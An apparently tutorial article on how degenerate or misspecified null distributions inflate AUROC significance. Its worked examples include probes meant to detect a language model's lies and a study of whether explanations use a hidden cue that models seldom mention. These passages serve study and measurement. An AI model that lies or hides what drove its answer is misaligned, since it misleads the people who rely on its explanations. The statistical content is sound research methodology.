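# Degenerate null distributions and how they make a detection metric look better than chance

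## AUROC, chance and the null distribution

A null distribution is the set of values, with their probabilities, that a measurement would take over many repetitions if there were nothing to find. Suppose a researcher trains a classifier to tell a language model's lies from its honest answers, and it does a little better than a coin flip. Before believing the result, she needs the null distribution to tell her how often a worthless classifier would do as well. A null distribution is *degenerate* when all its probability is on a single value. Chance performance then appears to be fixed when it actually varies, so any other result looks like a discovery, even one that a worthless classifier would reach one time in three.

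Evaluators usually build the null distribution themselves by shuffling part of the data, recomputing the metric, and repeating this a few thousand times. A badly designed shuffle runs without an error message and often produces a plausible histogram, so the fault tends to go unnoticed unless someone knows roughly what the histogram should look like. For the AUROC, the usual measure of a detector, a little arithmetic is enough to work this out.

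### From a text to a score

A detector is any procedure that gives each example a numerical score, where higher scores are meant to indicate the property being detected. A membership test scores documents by how likely they are to have been in a model's training data. A watermark test scores text by how strongly it shows a statistical pattern that the generating system added. A probe scores text using a language model's internal activations as it processes the text.

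A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on a model's internal activations. For every token (a word or a piece of one), each layer of the model produces a list of numbers, often several thousand long. The researcher picks a layer and either takes the list at one token, commonly the last, or averages the lists over all tokens, so that each text becomes one vector, h. A linear probe consists of a second vector of the same length, w, and a constant, b. Its score is w·h + b, where w·h is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two vectors. For example, if h = (0.2, −1.0, 0.5) and w = (1, −0.5, 2), then w·h = 0.2 + 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.7. The vector w is a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far along it the text lies.

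The researcher fits the entries of w, typically by logistic regression, on texts already known to be positive (the property is present) or negative (it is absent). She should then evaluate the probe on texts that were not used for fitting. Each of these texts has a score and a label, and the analysis from there is largely the same whether the scores came from a probe, a membership test or a radiologist.

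### Counting pairs

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of positives that a detector catches against the share of negatives that it wrongly flags, as the threshold for flagging moves. Hanley and McNeil (1982) explain in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* that the area is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Each pair of one positive and one negative counts 1 if the positive scores higher, ½ if the two tie and 0 if the negative scores higher. The AUROC is the average over all such pairs.

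If three positives have scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three negatives have scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, there are nine positive-negative pairs. The positives at 0.9 and 0.7 score higher than all three negatives, and the positive at 0.4 scores higher than two of them. The positive therefore scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.889. Hanley and McNeil did the same count on real data, in which one reader rated 109 CT images from patients with neurological problems on a five-point scale. The 51 abnormal and 58 normal images form 2,958 pairs, and the abnormal images received 2,642 points, which gives an AUROC of 0.893.

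AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Roberts, Hazan and colleagues (2023) point out in *The curious case of the test set AUROC* that rescaling the scores without changing their order leaves the curve and the area unchanged. The constant b in a probe therefore makes no difference, and neither does converting the scores to probabilities. Roberts and colleagues criticize this property because a detector can have the same AUROC on two datasets even when its scores have drifted so far that a threshold chosen on the first fails on the second. The same property makes it easier to build a null distribution, because shuffling the labels over any set of scores without ties gives AUROCs whose distribution depends only on the number of positives and the number of negatives.

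### Twenty labelings

Whether an AUROC of 0.889 is strong depends on the null hypothesis, the precise statement of what would be true if the claim being tested were false. Here the claim is that the detector picks out positives, and the simplest null hypothesis is that its scores are unrelated to the labels.

If that is true, any three of the six scores were equally likely to get the "positive" labels. Such labels are called exchangeable, meaning that swapping them does not change the probability of the data. A permutation test therefore reassigns the labels repeatedly, recomputes the AUROC each time, and compares the observed AUROC with these recomputed values, called null draws. There are only 20 ways to choose three scores out of six, so the whole null distribution fits in a small table.

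| Pairs won, of 9 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Labelings | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Two labelings do at least as well as the observed one: the observed labeling itself, and the one that puts the positives at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. The p-value is the share of the null distribution at least as favourable to the detector as the observed result, so p = 2/20 = 0.10. A detector with no signal would match this 0.889 one time in ten, and most fields ask for one in twenty or better before they call a result significant. Even a perfect 1.0 on six examples would only just get there. (The p-value is not the probability that the detector is worthless. It takes worthlessness as given and asks how often a result this good would turn up anyway.)

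With 50 positives and 50 negatives there are about 10²⁹ possible labelings, so evaluators use a few thousand drawn at random. The logic is the same, and the test still assumes exchangeability, which depends on how the data arose and can't be created by shuffling. For example, if ten paraphrases of one prompt must share a label, their labels are not individually exchangeable with those of other prompts.

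### How wide chance is

Nobody needs a computer for the simplest case. Mann and Whitney (1947), in *On a Test of Whether one of Two Random Variables is Stochastically*, worked out the exact null distribution of the number of pairs won, which they called U, and tabulated it for samples of up to eight against eight. By that size, they noted, it is already almost normal. Write n1 for the number of positives and n0 for the number of negatives. Under the null hypothesis U has mean n1·n0/2 and variance n1·n0·(n1 + n0 + 1)/12, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Mann-Whitney test* entry gives them. The AUROC is U divided by n1·n0. Its mean under the null is therefore 0.5, and its standard deviation is

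SD = √( (n1 + n0 + 1) / (12 · n1 · n0) ).

For the six scores above, this gives a standard deviation of 0.255, so an AUROC of 0.889 is about one and a half standard deviations above 0.5. The table covers more realistic sample sizes and shows the AUROC that a single worthless detector exceeds one time in twenty (0.5 plus 1.645 standard deviations).

| Examples per class | SD of AUROC under the null | Passed by chance 1 time in 20 |
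|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.092 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.058 | 0.60 |
| 500 | 0.018 | 0.53 |

If an evaluation with 50 examples per class reports a shuffled baseline of "0.50 ± 0.01", something has gone wrong with the baseline, since plain label-shuffling with distinct scores gives a standard deviation of 0.058. Heavy ties reduce this somewhat. One innocent explanation is that ± 0.01 is the uncertainty in the average of the shuffles. That uncertainty shrinks as more shuffles are added, and it doesn't measure how far a single worthless detector's AUROC can fall from 0.50 by chance.

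The standard deviation depends mostly on the size of the smaller class. With 10 positives and 990 negatives it is 0.092, the same as with 20 of each. Adding more negatives hardly helps, because with 10 positives the standard deviation never falls below 0.091. *Beware the Null Hypothesis* (Forman and Cohen, 2005) warns that, for classifiers in general, the danger of mistaking chance for skill is greatest when the test set has few positives or few negatives, however large the training set.

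Forman and Cohen also published tables of critical values (the level a result must pass to count as significant) for AUROC, accuracy, F-measure and the number of true positives in the top ten. Their tables cover a harder case than the one above, in which several classifiers are measured on a common test set and the best is reported. The null hypothesis is that the best classifier is only the luckiest of a set of random ones. If twenty worthless detectors are tested on 50 examples per class, and their luck is independent, the best AUROC exceeds 0.66 one time in twenty, whereas a single worthless detector exceeds 0.60 equally often. A probe with an AUROC of 0.63 would therefore be significant if it were the only one the researcher tried, but not if it were the best of twenty.

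The null standard deviation is often confused with the error bar around an observed AUROC. The first measures how much a worthless detector's AUROC varies around 0.5, while the second measures how much the observed detector's AUROC would vary from sample to sample. The error bar has no comparable universal formula. *Powerful statistical inference for nested data using sufficient summary statistics* (2017) notes that the variance depends on the data once the true AUROC differs from 0.5. Hanley and McNeil's general formula therefore needs two further probabilities, one of which is the chance that two random abnormal images both outrank one random normal image. Their formula gives 0.032 for their CT reader, while the null formula for groups of 51 and 58 images gives 0.056, ignoring ties. Using 0.032 as the standard deviation of a null centred on 0.5 would make the null only a little over half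 as wide as it should be.

### No information, or no advantage

Mann and Whitney derived the formula above on the assumption that positives and negatives have identical score distributions, meaning that the scores are unrelated to the labels. This is not the same as assuming only that the AUROC is 0.5.

In *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination*, Grendár (2025) gives an example where the true AUROC is 0.5 even though the two classes have different distributions. He draws 1,000 examples of each class from normal distributions centred on zero, one with standard deviation 0.1 and the other with 3. A random member of one class is equally likely to fall above or below a random member of the other, so the true AUROC is 0.5. Across 10,000 simulations, the measured AUROC averaged 0.500 with a standard deviation of 0.0155. The formula gives a standard deviation of only 0.0129, and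 so does shuffling the labels, because shuffling depends only on ranks. Using that narrower null to test "AUROC = 0.5" at the 5% level would wrongly reject it about 9% of the time.

Grendár concludes that textbooks state the null hypothesis of this test wrongly and that it should read "AUROC = 0.5". That seems too quick for judging detectors, because the scores in the example do carry information about the labels. A new detector that flags every text whose score is far from zero in either direction has an AUROC of 0.98. The shuffle is a valid test of the hypothesis that the scores carry no information about the labels, which is false here. It is not a valid test of the hypothesis that high scores do not favour either class, which is true here. Testing that second hypothesis alone requires a null distribution with a different width. *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (2020) describes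 the same difficulty in comparing one model's AUROC between two groups of people. If the groups have the same AUROC but differ in other ways, the variance of the shuffled values may not match the variance of the real ones. The standard fix is to divide the statistic by an estimate of its standard deviation, computed separately for the real data and for each shuffle.

The formula's error matters little in practice when the classes are the same size. Grendár's example is close to the worst case for equal classes, and the true spread there is only about 20% wider than the formula's value. The error can matter more with ten positives and 990 negatives. If the positives are the widely scattered class, the true standard deviation can approach 0.158, compared with the formula's value of 0.092.

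### Two meanings of "the null"

People who work on detectors use "the null" for two different objects, and some confusion in this area is nothing deeper than that.

"Null distribution" can mean the set of scores that the negative examples receive. In watermark detection, for instance, the null scores are the scores of ordinary text with no watermark. In the six-score example, they are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. These scores are on the detector's own scale and are used to set a threshold. To flag at most 1% of ordinary texts, researchers use the score that only 1% of ordinary texts exceed.

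The other is the distribution of the *metric* over repetitions. In the same example, it is the 20 AUROCs in the table of labelings. They run from 0 to 1 whatever the detector's scale, and they are used to decide whether an observed AUROC is surprising. Adding negative examples fills in the histogram of negative scores without narrowing it, but it does narrow the distribution of the metric, by the formula above. A detector can have a broad histogram of negative scores and a collapsed null distribution for its AUROC, so a plot of the scores can't rule out a collapsed null distribution. From here on, "null distribution" or "null" means the distribution of the metric.

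### Degenerate and misspecified nulls

In probability theory, a null distribution is degenerate if it puts all its mass on one value, so its variance is zero. In practice, the term also covers nulls whose draws differ only in the third or fourth decimal place, because the effect on the conclusion is the same.

A degenerate null distribution can be correct. A detector that gives every text the same score ties on every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5 under any labeling, which matches its observed AUROC. The null becomes misleading when the observed value comes from a process that can vary but the null draws come from one that cannot. Suppose a probe reaches an AUROC of 0.52 on 50 examples per class, and the evaluator uses a thousand runs of a constant detector as the chance baseline. Every run gives 0.5, so the probe beats them all and the evaluator reports p < 0.001. Shuffling the labels instead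 would show that a worthless detector reaches 0.52 or higher more than a third of the time.

Degenerate nulls are an extreme case of *misspecified* nulls. A null is misspecified when the process that produced it differs from the one that would operate if the claim were false, so that its centre, spread or meaning is wrong. This can make a detector look worse, for example when the null is so wide that it hides a real signal, but the errors that tend to be published are those that make a detector look better. These errors are of four kinds: no spread, too little spread, the wrong centre and the wrong question.

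A probe with an AUROC of 0.58 on 50 examples per class has a p-value of about 0.08 against the plain shuffled null, which has a standard deviation of 0.058. That result is suggestive at best. If the null's standard deviation were too small, say 0.02, the same AUROC would be four standard deviations above chance and would look conclusive. If the null had no spread at all, the AUROC would be infinitely many standard deviations from chance.

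A null distribution with a reasonable width can still mislead if its centre is wrong. Some evaluators flip any detector with an AUROC below 0.5, reasoning that a reliably wrong detector is as useful as a reliably right one. This is reasonable, but flipping raises a worthless detector's average AUROC to about 0.546 with 50 examples per class, so the null has to move up too. This correction doubles the p-value for an AUROC of 0.58 to about 0.17.

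Testing the wrong question is the hardest fault to see, because the null distribution can still be statistically flawless. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2018), in *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health*, trained classifiers to recognise Parkinson's disease from phone sensor readings of people walking, and got AUROCs above 0.81. Freely shuffling the labels gives a null centred on 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.018 for their 331 cases and 1,255 controls, so the classifiers had clearly learned something. But the patients were mostly older than the controls, and age changes how people walk. When Chaibub Neto and colleagues shuffled labels only among people of the same sex and similar age, the centre of the null moved to around 0.7. They estimated that the AUROC would be roughly 0.66 without the contribution of age and sex.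 Free shuffling correctly tested whether the scores were related to the labels at all, but not whether the classifiers had detected the disease itself, which was the claim.

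## Writing the claim down before choosing what to shuffle

For the Parkinson's classifiers, the free shuffle and the shuffle within sex and age groups were both sound, but they tested different claims. The choice of shuffle therefore determines which claim is tested, and an evaluator who chooses by habit usually tests the weakest claim available.

A shuffle moves the pieces that the null hypothesis treats as interchangeable. Everything else stays in place and can raise the metric in the null draws as it did in the real data. If text length stays tied to the labels, a detector that responds only to length does as well on the shuffled data as on the real data, so its score does not count as better than chance. So it helps to write down the null hypothesis first, then what moves, what stays fixed and what a rejection would support.

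Writing the claim down can change what to shuffle. Suppose the claim is that a detector works less well for one group of people than for another. If one group contains more positives, shuffling group membership among everybody also evens out the share of positives, which has nothing to do with how well the detector works. *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* describes shuffling membership among the positives and, separately, among the negatives. The null hypothesis is then that positives have the same distribution in both groups, and so do negatives. The groups can still differ in their share of positives.

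### Five claims about a detector

The table lists five common claims. A confound is a property, such as length, topic or source, that differs between the classes but is not what the detector is meant to detect.

| Claim | Null hypothesis | What moves | What stays fixed | What a rejection supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The scores are associated with the labels | The scores are unrelated to the labels | Labels, among all examples | Scores and class sizes | The scores carry some information about the labels, from any source |
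| The trained detector beats an arbitrary one | The trained direction separates the classes no better than a typical direction chosen without the labels | The direction | Examples, activations and labels | Training found a better direction than arbitrary choice usually would |
| It detects the concept and not a confound | Among examples alike in the confound, the scores are unrelated to the labels | Labels, only among examples alike in the confound | Scores, and the link between confound and labels | The scores carry information that the named confound does not explain |
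| It works on new people, prompts or datasets | On people, prompts or datasets absent from training, the scores are unrelated to the labels | Labels, one whole person, prompt or dataset at a time | The grouping of examples, and the procedure for fitting and testing | The detector beats chance on new cases like those sampled |
| It beats a simpler method | The two methods' scores for an example could trade places without changing the probability of the data | Which method each score belongs to | Examples, labels and the pair of scores for each example | The two methods differ, and the better AUROC is unlikely to be luck |

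Passing one of these tests is weak evidence for the other claims. A probe can beat thousands of random directions because it has learned text length, and a detector free of confounds can still fail on new prompts.

To test a detector on new people, the evaluator keeps some people out of training and shuffles labels person by person, so that all of one person's recordings change label together. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026) applies this to Depresjon, a dataset for detecting depression. With a fixed classification pipeline, the null centred on 0.502 and one draw in twenty exceeded 0.676. When each draw also repeated the step that selects the pipeline's configuration, the same permutations gave a null centred on 0.564, with one draw in twenty above 0.715. A result of 0.70 would pass against the first null and fail against the second. They belong to slightly different claims,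 one about a pipeline that came with its settings and the other about a procedure that picks them. (The shift between the two still needs confirming with at least 999 permutations.)

Shuffling can also leave something fixed by accident. In the same work, the cross-validation folds (the portions of the data that take turns as the test set) had balanced class proportions. Keeping those folds while shuffling left them balanced for the original labels rather than the shuffled ones. Drawing new folds for every shuffle raised the null's mean from 0.471 to 0.499 and lowered its largest value from 0.821 to 0.709.

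To support a claim about new datasets, an evaluator needs several of them. Suppose a detector does well on four datasets that it never saw in training. The evaluator can flip all the labels in a dataset at once, which turns an AUROC of 0.7 into 0.3. With four datasets, there are only 16 combinations of flipped and unflipped labels, so p can't go below 1/16, about 0.06, no matter how many examples each dataset has. Shuffling the examples individually might give p = 0.001, but that would only support a claim about new examples from the same four datasets.

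Claims to beat a simpler method often rest on two separate tests against chance, which don't compare the methods. With 50 examples per class, an AUROC of 0.64 has a p-value of about 0.008 and an AUROC of 0.58 has one of about 0.08, so only the first is significant. But the difference is 0.06, and if the two methods' sampling errors are independent, its standard deviation is about 0.08, so chance alone would produce a gap this large more than one time in five. A direct test converts each method's scores to ranks, swaps each example's two ranks with probability one half, and recomputes the difference in AUROC. Strictly, this tests whether the methods are interchangeable, which is a stronger condition than equal AUROCs.

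### What the ordinary label shuffle breaks

Shuffling labels freely destroys any link between the scores and the concept, along with any link through length, topic, author, prompt template or anything else that differed between the classes. A significant result therefore shows that at least one of these links existed, but not which one.

Suppose a researcher tests a lie detector on 50 lies and 50 honest answers. Forty of the lies are long and ten are short, while ten of the honest answers are long and forty are short. The detector uses only length, giving every long text a 1 and every short text a 0. Among all pairs of one lie and one honest answer, the lie scores higher in 64% and ties in 32%, which gives an AUROC of 0.80. Shuffling the labels freely produces a null with a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.050, so 0.80 is six standard deviations above chance. That test is correct,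 because the scores and labels are related. If labels are shuffled only among texts of the same length, 40 of the long texts are lies in every shuffle, so the AUROC is always 0.80 and p = 1. This null is degenerate, but it is the right one for testing the claim that the detector responds to something besides length.

*Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles* (2026) evaluates predictions from scanpaths, the paths people's eyes take as they read. One task is to predict correctness from data pooled across several programs. The shuffle moves labels only within a program, so the shuffled data keep any information about which program it was. For one descriptor of the scanpath, its dispersion, the null distribution was centred on an AUROC of 0.71. Nearly all of an AUROC of 0.72 for that descriptor would therefore come from recognising the program, even though the score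 would look impressive beside 0.5.

The free shuffle is still worth running. It is cheap, and a detector that fails it usually has no association left to explain. (The exception is a confound that works against the detector and hides a real signal.)

### One AUROC against eight nulls

*Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data* (Jonnalagedda, Baidya et al., 2026) compares a single AUROC with eight nulls. The data cover 2,901 US public firms over 31 quarters. They record which of 71 types of corporate action each firm reported, such as completing an acquisition, and how 11 items in its accounts changed. Annotators who had not seen these data judged pairs of one action and one item. They labelled 429 pairs "not direct" and 222 "direct", meaning that the action affects the item by a route that includes no other recorded variable.

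The detector is a simple statistical test. For each pair, it compares how the item changed in firms that took the action with how it changed in firms that did not, over four quarters starting with the quarter of the action. A smaller p-value gives a higher score. Common actions tend to get smaller p-values whatever their effects, so the AUROC only compares direct and not-direct pairs that share an action. The AUROC was 0.658.

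| Null | What it keeps | Mean | SD | 0.658 minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permute the labels within each action | Which firms acted, and when | 0.501 | 0.033 | 0.157 |
| Swap whole action histories between firms | The labels, and the timing within each history | 0.501 | 0.031 | 0.157 |
| Shift each firm's actions in time by at least five quarters | The labels, and which firms acted | 0.538 | 0.027 | 0.120 |

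The remaining nulls shuffle individual firm-quarters, swap histories only between similarly active firms, or shift actions by other rules. Their means are 0.514, 0.527, 0.531, 0.549 and 0.556. Each null has 400 draws, and none reached 0.658, so p is at most 0.0025 in every case. These p-values don't show how much the choice of null matters. The excess over the null's mean ranges from 0.157 down to 0.102, so about a third of the apparent effect depends on that choice.

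The shifted nulls are above 0.5 because firms that take an action differ from firms that don't, by more in some items than in others, and the "direct" labels are concentrated on certain items. Moving an action to the wrong quarter changes neither fact, so the test still tends to rank direct pairs above not-direct ones. Permuting labels or swapping histories between firms removes both this pattern and the effect of interest, so a detector compared with those nulls gets credit for both.

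For this reason Jonnalagedda and colleagues used the shift within each firm as their primary null. They excluded shifts of less than five quarters because the test covers four quarters, and a short shift can leave the real effect inside that window. When they shifted every action by one quarter, the AUROC was 0.627 in one direction and 0.675 in the other, close to the original 0.658. At five to eight quarters it fell to between 0.480 and 0.507. Allowing short shifts raises the null's mean and makes the test look stricter, but only because some of the null draws still contain the effect.

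This seems like the right choice for the claim that the timing of corporate actions carries information about the labels. A placebo test supports it. Scoring each action against changes that preceded it gave 0.568, compared with a null of 0.540 (p = 0.15).

Whether the detector beats a simpler method is a separate question. A score that ignores the firms' data and counts how often the annotators called the same item direct for other actions reaches 0.860. Jonnalagedda and colleagues treat this score as a measure of what the item alone predicts, not as a competing method. They also rank pairs within each item, where any score based only on the item gets 0.5 and their test gets 0.564.

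Comparing each method with its own null can also reverse a ranking of methods. Longitudinal LiNGAM, an algorithm for inferring causes from data over time, has an AUROC of 0.700 on the firm data, while simply averaging the change after each action gives 0.646. When Jonnalagedda and colleagues reran each method on shifted data, LiNGAM exceeded its own null by 0.057 and the simple average exceeded its null by 0.111. The 90% intervals for these differences overlap, so the result doesn't establish that the simple average is better, but it removes most of the reason for preferring LiNGAM.

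### Two nulls for one direction

Every null led to the same conclusion about significance with the firm data, but *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) reports a case where two nulls led to different conclusions. The problem is the same there, although the statistic is not an AUROC.

Each experiment begins with a multiple-choice question and a cue, a sentence saying that an expert favours one of the wrong options. The cue raised the rate at which three language models chose that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but the models seldom mentioned it when asked to explain their answers. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether the computation that produced the explanation still used the cue.

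He fitted directions in activation space that track which option the cue named, and erased each text's component along the relevant direction. He then measured how far this moved the model's probabilities for the first token of the explanation towards those it would have given under a different cue. In Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, the directions accounted for about 95% of the variation between cues in held-out activations. Erasing the components moved the probabilities only 0.28% of the way, but this was the largest effect of the cue in the study.

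The covariance-matched null replaces the fitted direction with a random one, weighted toward the directions in which activations vary most. The shuffled-label null repeats the fitting procedure after scrambling which option each cue named. Eftekharizadeh writes that the two "answer different questions". The first tests whether erasing any typical direction would have the same effect, and the second tests whether the fitting procedure would produce that effect without correct information about what the cues said.

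The real direction beat the covariance-matched null in all three runs. But directions fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of its effect, and the rule Eftekharizadeh set in advance required confidence that this share was below half. The share is probably this high because the scrambled fit still uses real differences between activations under two cues, so it can capture the model's general response to a change of cue. An evaluator who ran only the covariance-matched null would have attributed that general response to the specific option named.

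Both comparisons call for caution. Scrambling the labels also changes which options the fit compares with each other, so the labels are not the only difference between the null and the real fit. The random directions removed about 1.9 times as much of the activations as the real direction did, but this would tend to inflate the null's effect, so it is unlikely to explain why the real direction had a larger effect. Eftekharizadeh reads the failure to beat the shuffled-label null as "not established", because the explanation might depend on the cue through a route that these edits did not affect.

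Eftekharizadeh also tested whether information about the cue carried over from the pass in which a model answered to the pass in which it explained its answer. Copying activations from the first pass into the second moved the output by 0.194. This claim needed a different control, which was to copy activations from a pass with a different cue. That moved the output by 0.189, so the first result alone doesn't show that information about the cue carried over.

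### Above one null and below another

The same result can lie above one reasonable null and below another. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 language models whether they could answer each question in six benchmarks, and recorded whether they actually could. They were testing the claim that a model knows its own particular abilities, beyond knowing which questions are hard for models in general.

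Moran and Whiting compared models in pairs. For models A and B, write p for performance on a question (1 if correct, 0 if not) and c for stated confidence (1 for yes, 0 for no). If models know their own abilities, the more confident of the two should tend to be the one that gets the question right. Moran and Whiting measured this with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation between the differences pA − pB and cA − cB. The covariance of those differences shows what goes into it:

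cov(pA − pB, cA − cB) = cov(pA, cA) + cov(pB, cB) − cov(pA, cB) − cov(pB, cA).

The first two terms measure how well each model's confidence tracks its own performance, and the last two measure how well it tracks the other model's performance.

One null shuffles all four lists independently across questions, so every term averages zero and τ is centred near zero. The observed values were slightly higher, averaging 0.037 on SQuAD, a benchmark of factual questions. Against this null, the models show a small but significant amount of self-knowledge.

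The other null keeps each model's calibration, meaning how well its confidence identifies the questions it gets right. It applies the same shuffle to a model's confidence and performance, but uses a different shuffle for each model. The first two terms remain, and the last two average to zero. This gives the τ we would expect if each model's confidence tracked its performance as well as it does now, but questions that were hard for one model were no harder than usual for another. On every benchmark except MathBench, a set of competition mathematics problems, the observed average was well below this null. Moran and Whiting conclude that almost all the calibration is shared between models.

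The comparison is good evidence of sharing, but weaker evidence that models lack knowledge of their own abilities. Suppose two models fail on mostly the same questions, and each reports its own ability with some random error. Their performances rarely differ, so most of the differences between them are errors in confidence, and τ falls below the calibration-preserving null even though each model is reporting on itself. Moran and Whiting tested the claim more directly by comparing only models with similar overall accuracy. In that comparison, τ fell to about zero on every benchmark except MathBench, where the models trained to reason step by step had often worked through the problem before saying whether they could solve it.

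## Null distributions that collapse to a single value

Most of the nulls compared so far had a believable spread, and the problem was what they tested. When a null collapses to a single value, the effect depends on what that value is. Almost any detector looks significant if the draws all land near 0.5, but even an excellent detector looks like chance if they land on the observed value.

### Scores that stop varying

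Many evaluators build a chance condition by damaging the input and running the detector again, but the damage can remove everything the detector measures. Suppose a membership test counts how many passages of a document a language model completes word for word. When the evaluator shuffles each document's words, the count is zero for nearly every document, whether or not it was in the training data. Nearly every pair of one training document and one unseen document then ties, so the AUROC stays close to 0.5 however often the evaluator repeats the shuffling.

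The formula given earlier for the null's standard deviation assumes distinct scores, and ties reduce it. Write N for the total number of examples and t for the number that share a particular score. With the sum running over every group of tied examples,

SD = √( [ N + 1 − Σ(t³ − t) / (N(N − 1)) ] / (12 · n1 · n0) ).

If 96 of the scores for 50 positives and 50 negatives are tied at one value, t³ − t is 884,640, and dividing by 100 × 99 gives 89.4. Subtracting this reduces the term in square brackets from 101 to 11.6, and the standard deviation falls from 0.058 to 0.020. An observed AUROC of 0.56 is then about three standard deviations above chance instead of one.

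| Examples sharing one score, of 100 | SD of AUROC under the null | Distance of 0.56 from chance |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.058 | 1.0 SD |
| 50 | 0.054 | 1.1 SD |
| 80 | 0.041 | 1.5 SD |
| 90 | 0.030 | 2.0 SD |
| 96 | 0.020 | 3.0 SD |
| 99 | 0.010 | 6.0 SD |

Because the formula cubes t, moderate ties narrow the null only slightly. It narrows by 6% when half the examples share a score, and by 2% on a five-point rating scale with equal numbers at each point. The narrowing becomes severe only when almost the whole dataset has the same score.

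A narrow null is correct if the detector's real scores have the same ties. But an AUROC of 0.56 is impossible when 96 texts have tied scores. Even if the four untied texts are all positives at the top of the ranking, they rank above the negative text in 200 pairs and the other 2,300 pairs tie, which gives 0.54. An observed 0.56 must therefore come from a different kind of scores than the null draws. No null draw can reach 0.56, so a thousand draws give p = 1/1001. Shuffling the labels over the detector's own distinct scores would give a p-value of about 0.15.

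That shuffle is the simplest repair for a detector that was fixed in advance, since the ties then match automatically. A probe that the researcher refits on shuffled labels needs more care. Logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which penalizes the total absolute size of the weights, sets every weight to exactly zero when no activation predicts the labels well enough, so the probe gives every text the same score. If the real probe went through the same procedure, the resulting cluster of draws at 0.5 is legitimate, because the procedure usually does produce a constant score when the activations and labels are unrelated. The cluster is misleading if the researcher tuned the penalty on the real labels and reused it for the shuffled ones, which is one reason to repeat the whole fitting procedure in every shuffle.

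A null can also narrow sharply without any ties. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) compares four nulls for studies that reconstruct features of speech, such as the envelope (the outline of the sound's loudness), from brain recordings. The metric is the correlation between the real feature and its reconstruction. The envelope and its reconstruction both change slowly. Shuffling the envelope's samples turns it into rapid noise, which averages out against the smooth reconstruction, so the null correlations bunch around zero. This null was by far the narrowest of the four.

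Two unrelated slow signals often drift together for a while by accident, and the shuffle removes that possibility. If neighbouring samples correlate at 0.95 in both signals and the correlation decays geometrically over time, the true spread is about 4.4 times the spread after shuffling, by a standard approximation. One alternative in the comparison keeps the slow drift by pairing each reconstruction with real speech from a different time. The true null is unknown, so the four can't be checked against it, but a null that removes the main source of accidental correlation is clearly too narrow.

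### The spread of the draws and the error of their mean

An evaluator can also start with valid null draws and lose their spread when summarizing them. Suppose 1,000 shuffles give AUROCs with a mean of 0.500 and a standard deviation of 0.058. The standard error of that mean is 0.058/√1000, or 0.0018, and a results table might list the baseline as "0.500 ± 0.002". An observed AUROC of 0.54 is then about 22 standard errors above the baseline but only 0.7 standard deviations above it, and a detector with no skill does at least that well about one time in four.

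With 10,000 shuffles instead of 1,000, the same 0.54 would be 69 standard errors away, even though the extra shuffles add no information about the detector. A one-sample t-test that compares the null draws with the observed value always has this flaw.

Reporting a null distribution's mean without its spread can also mislead, though less obviously. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a language model has answered a medical question correctly. With shuffled training labels, the AUROC averaged 0.488 over all layers, against 0.71 to 0.77 for the real probes. But in one of the 16 combinations of model and writing style, the best layer under shuffled labels reached 0.622. Although the real probes exceed that too, a probe at 0.60 would fall below it while still looking well above the 0.488 average.

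The standard error of the mean is the right measure for checking whether a null has the correct centre. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026), a randomized study of how language models turn written theories into programs, ran 512 shuffles for each analysis. The original software saved the mean, minimum and maximum of the shuffled AUROCs but not their standard deviation, so the shuffles had to be rerun. In three of four analyses, the mean was within 0.0014 of 0.5. In the fourth, it was 0.436, with a standard deviation of 0.063 and a standard error of 0.0028. That mean is 23 standard errors below 0.5, which too few shuffles can't explain. One of the study's measures subtracts the shuffled mean from the observed AUROC, so in this analysis a detector with an AUROC of exactly 0.5 would score 0.064 instead of 0.

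More shuffles do not help when the centre of the null depends on something other than shuffling. *Excess Separability* (2026) probes activations for signs that a language model saw benchmark questions during training, and corrects the null with a baseline estimated from a random split of reference texts. Shuffling labels leaves that baseline fixed, but across repeated splits its standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the permutation null. If the two sources of error are independent, the full spread is 1.6 to 1.9 times the spread from shuffling alone, so a result three standard deviations above chance by shuffling alone is less than two above when both sources are counted.

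Averaging can also cause problems before the evaluator computes the metric. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (2026) describes a control that made 20 shuffles and, in a first version, averaged their predictions before scoring them with log loss and the Brier score (the squared error of a predicted probability). Averaging predictions improves both scores. For example, if the right answer is 1 and two shuffles predict 0.9 and 0.1, their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.81, which average 0.41, but the averaged prediction of 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25. This gave the control an advantage over the real probe, which was a single model, so the corrected version scores each shuffle separately. In that case the error worked against the real probe, but it also reduced 20 null draws to one, leaving no spread to compare the probe's score with.

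### Shuffles that change nothing

Some randomisations don't change the metric, so every draw from the null distribution equals the observed value. This happens with AUROC when an evaluator reorders the rows of a dataset but keeps each score with its label, shuffles within strata that contain only one class, or randomises a probe's constant b, which doesn't change the order of the scores. The p-value is then 1, even for a detector with an AUROC of 0.95. Such faults are probably seldom published, because a p-value of 1 for a good detector prompts someone to look for the bug.

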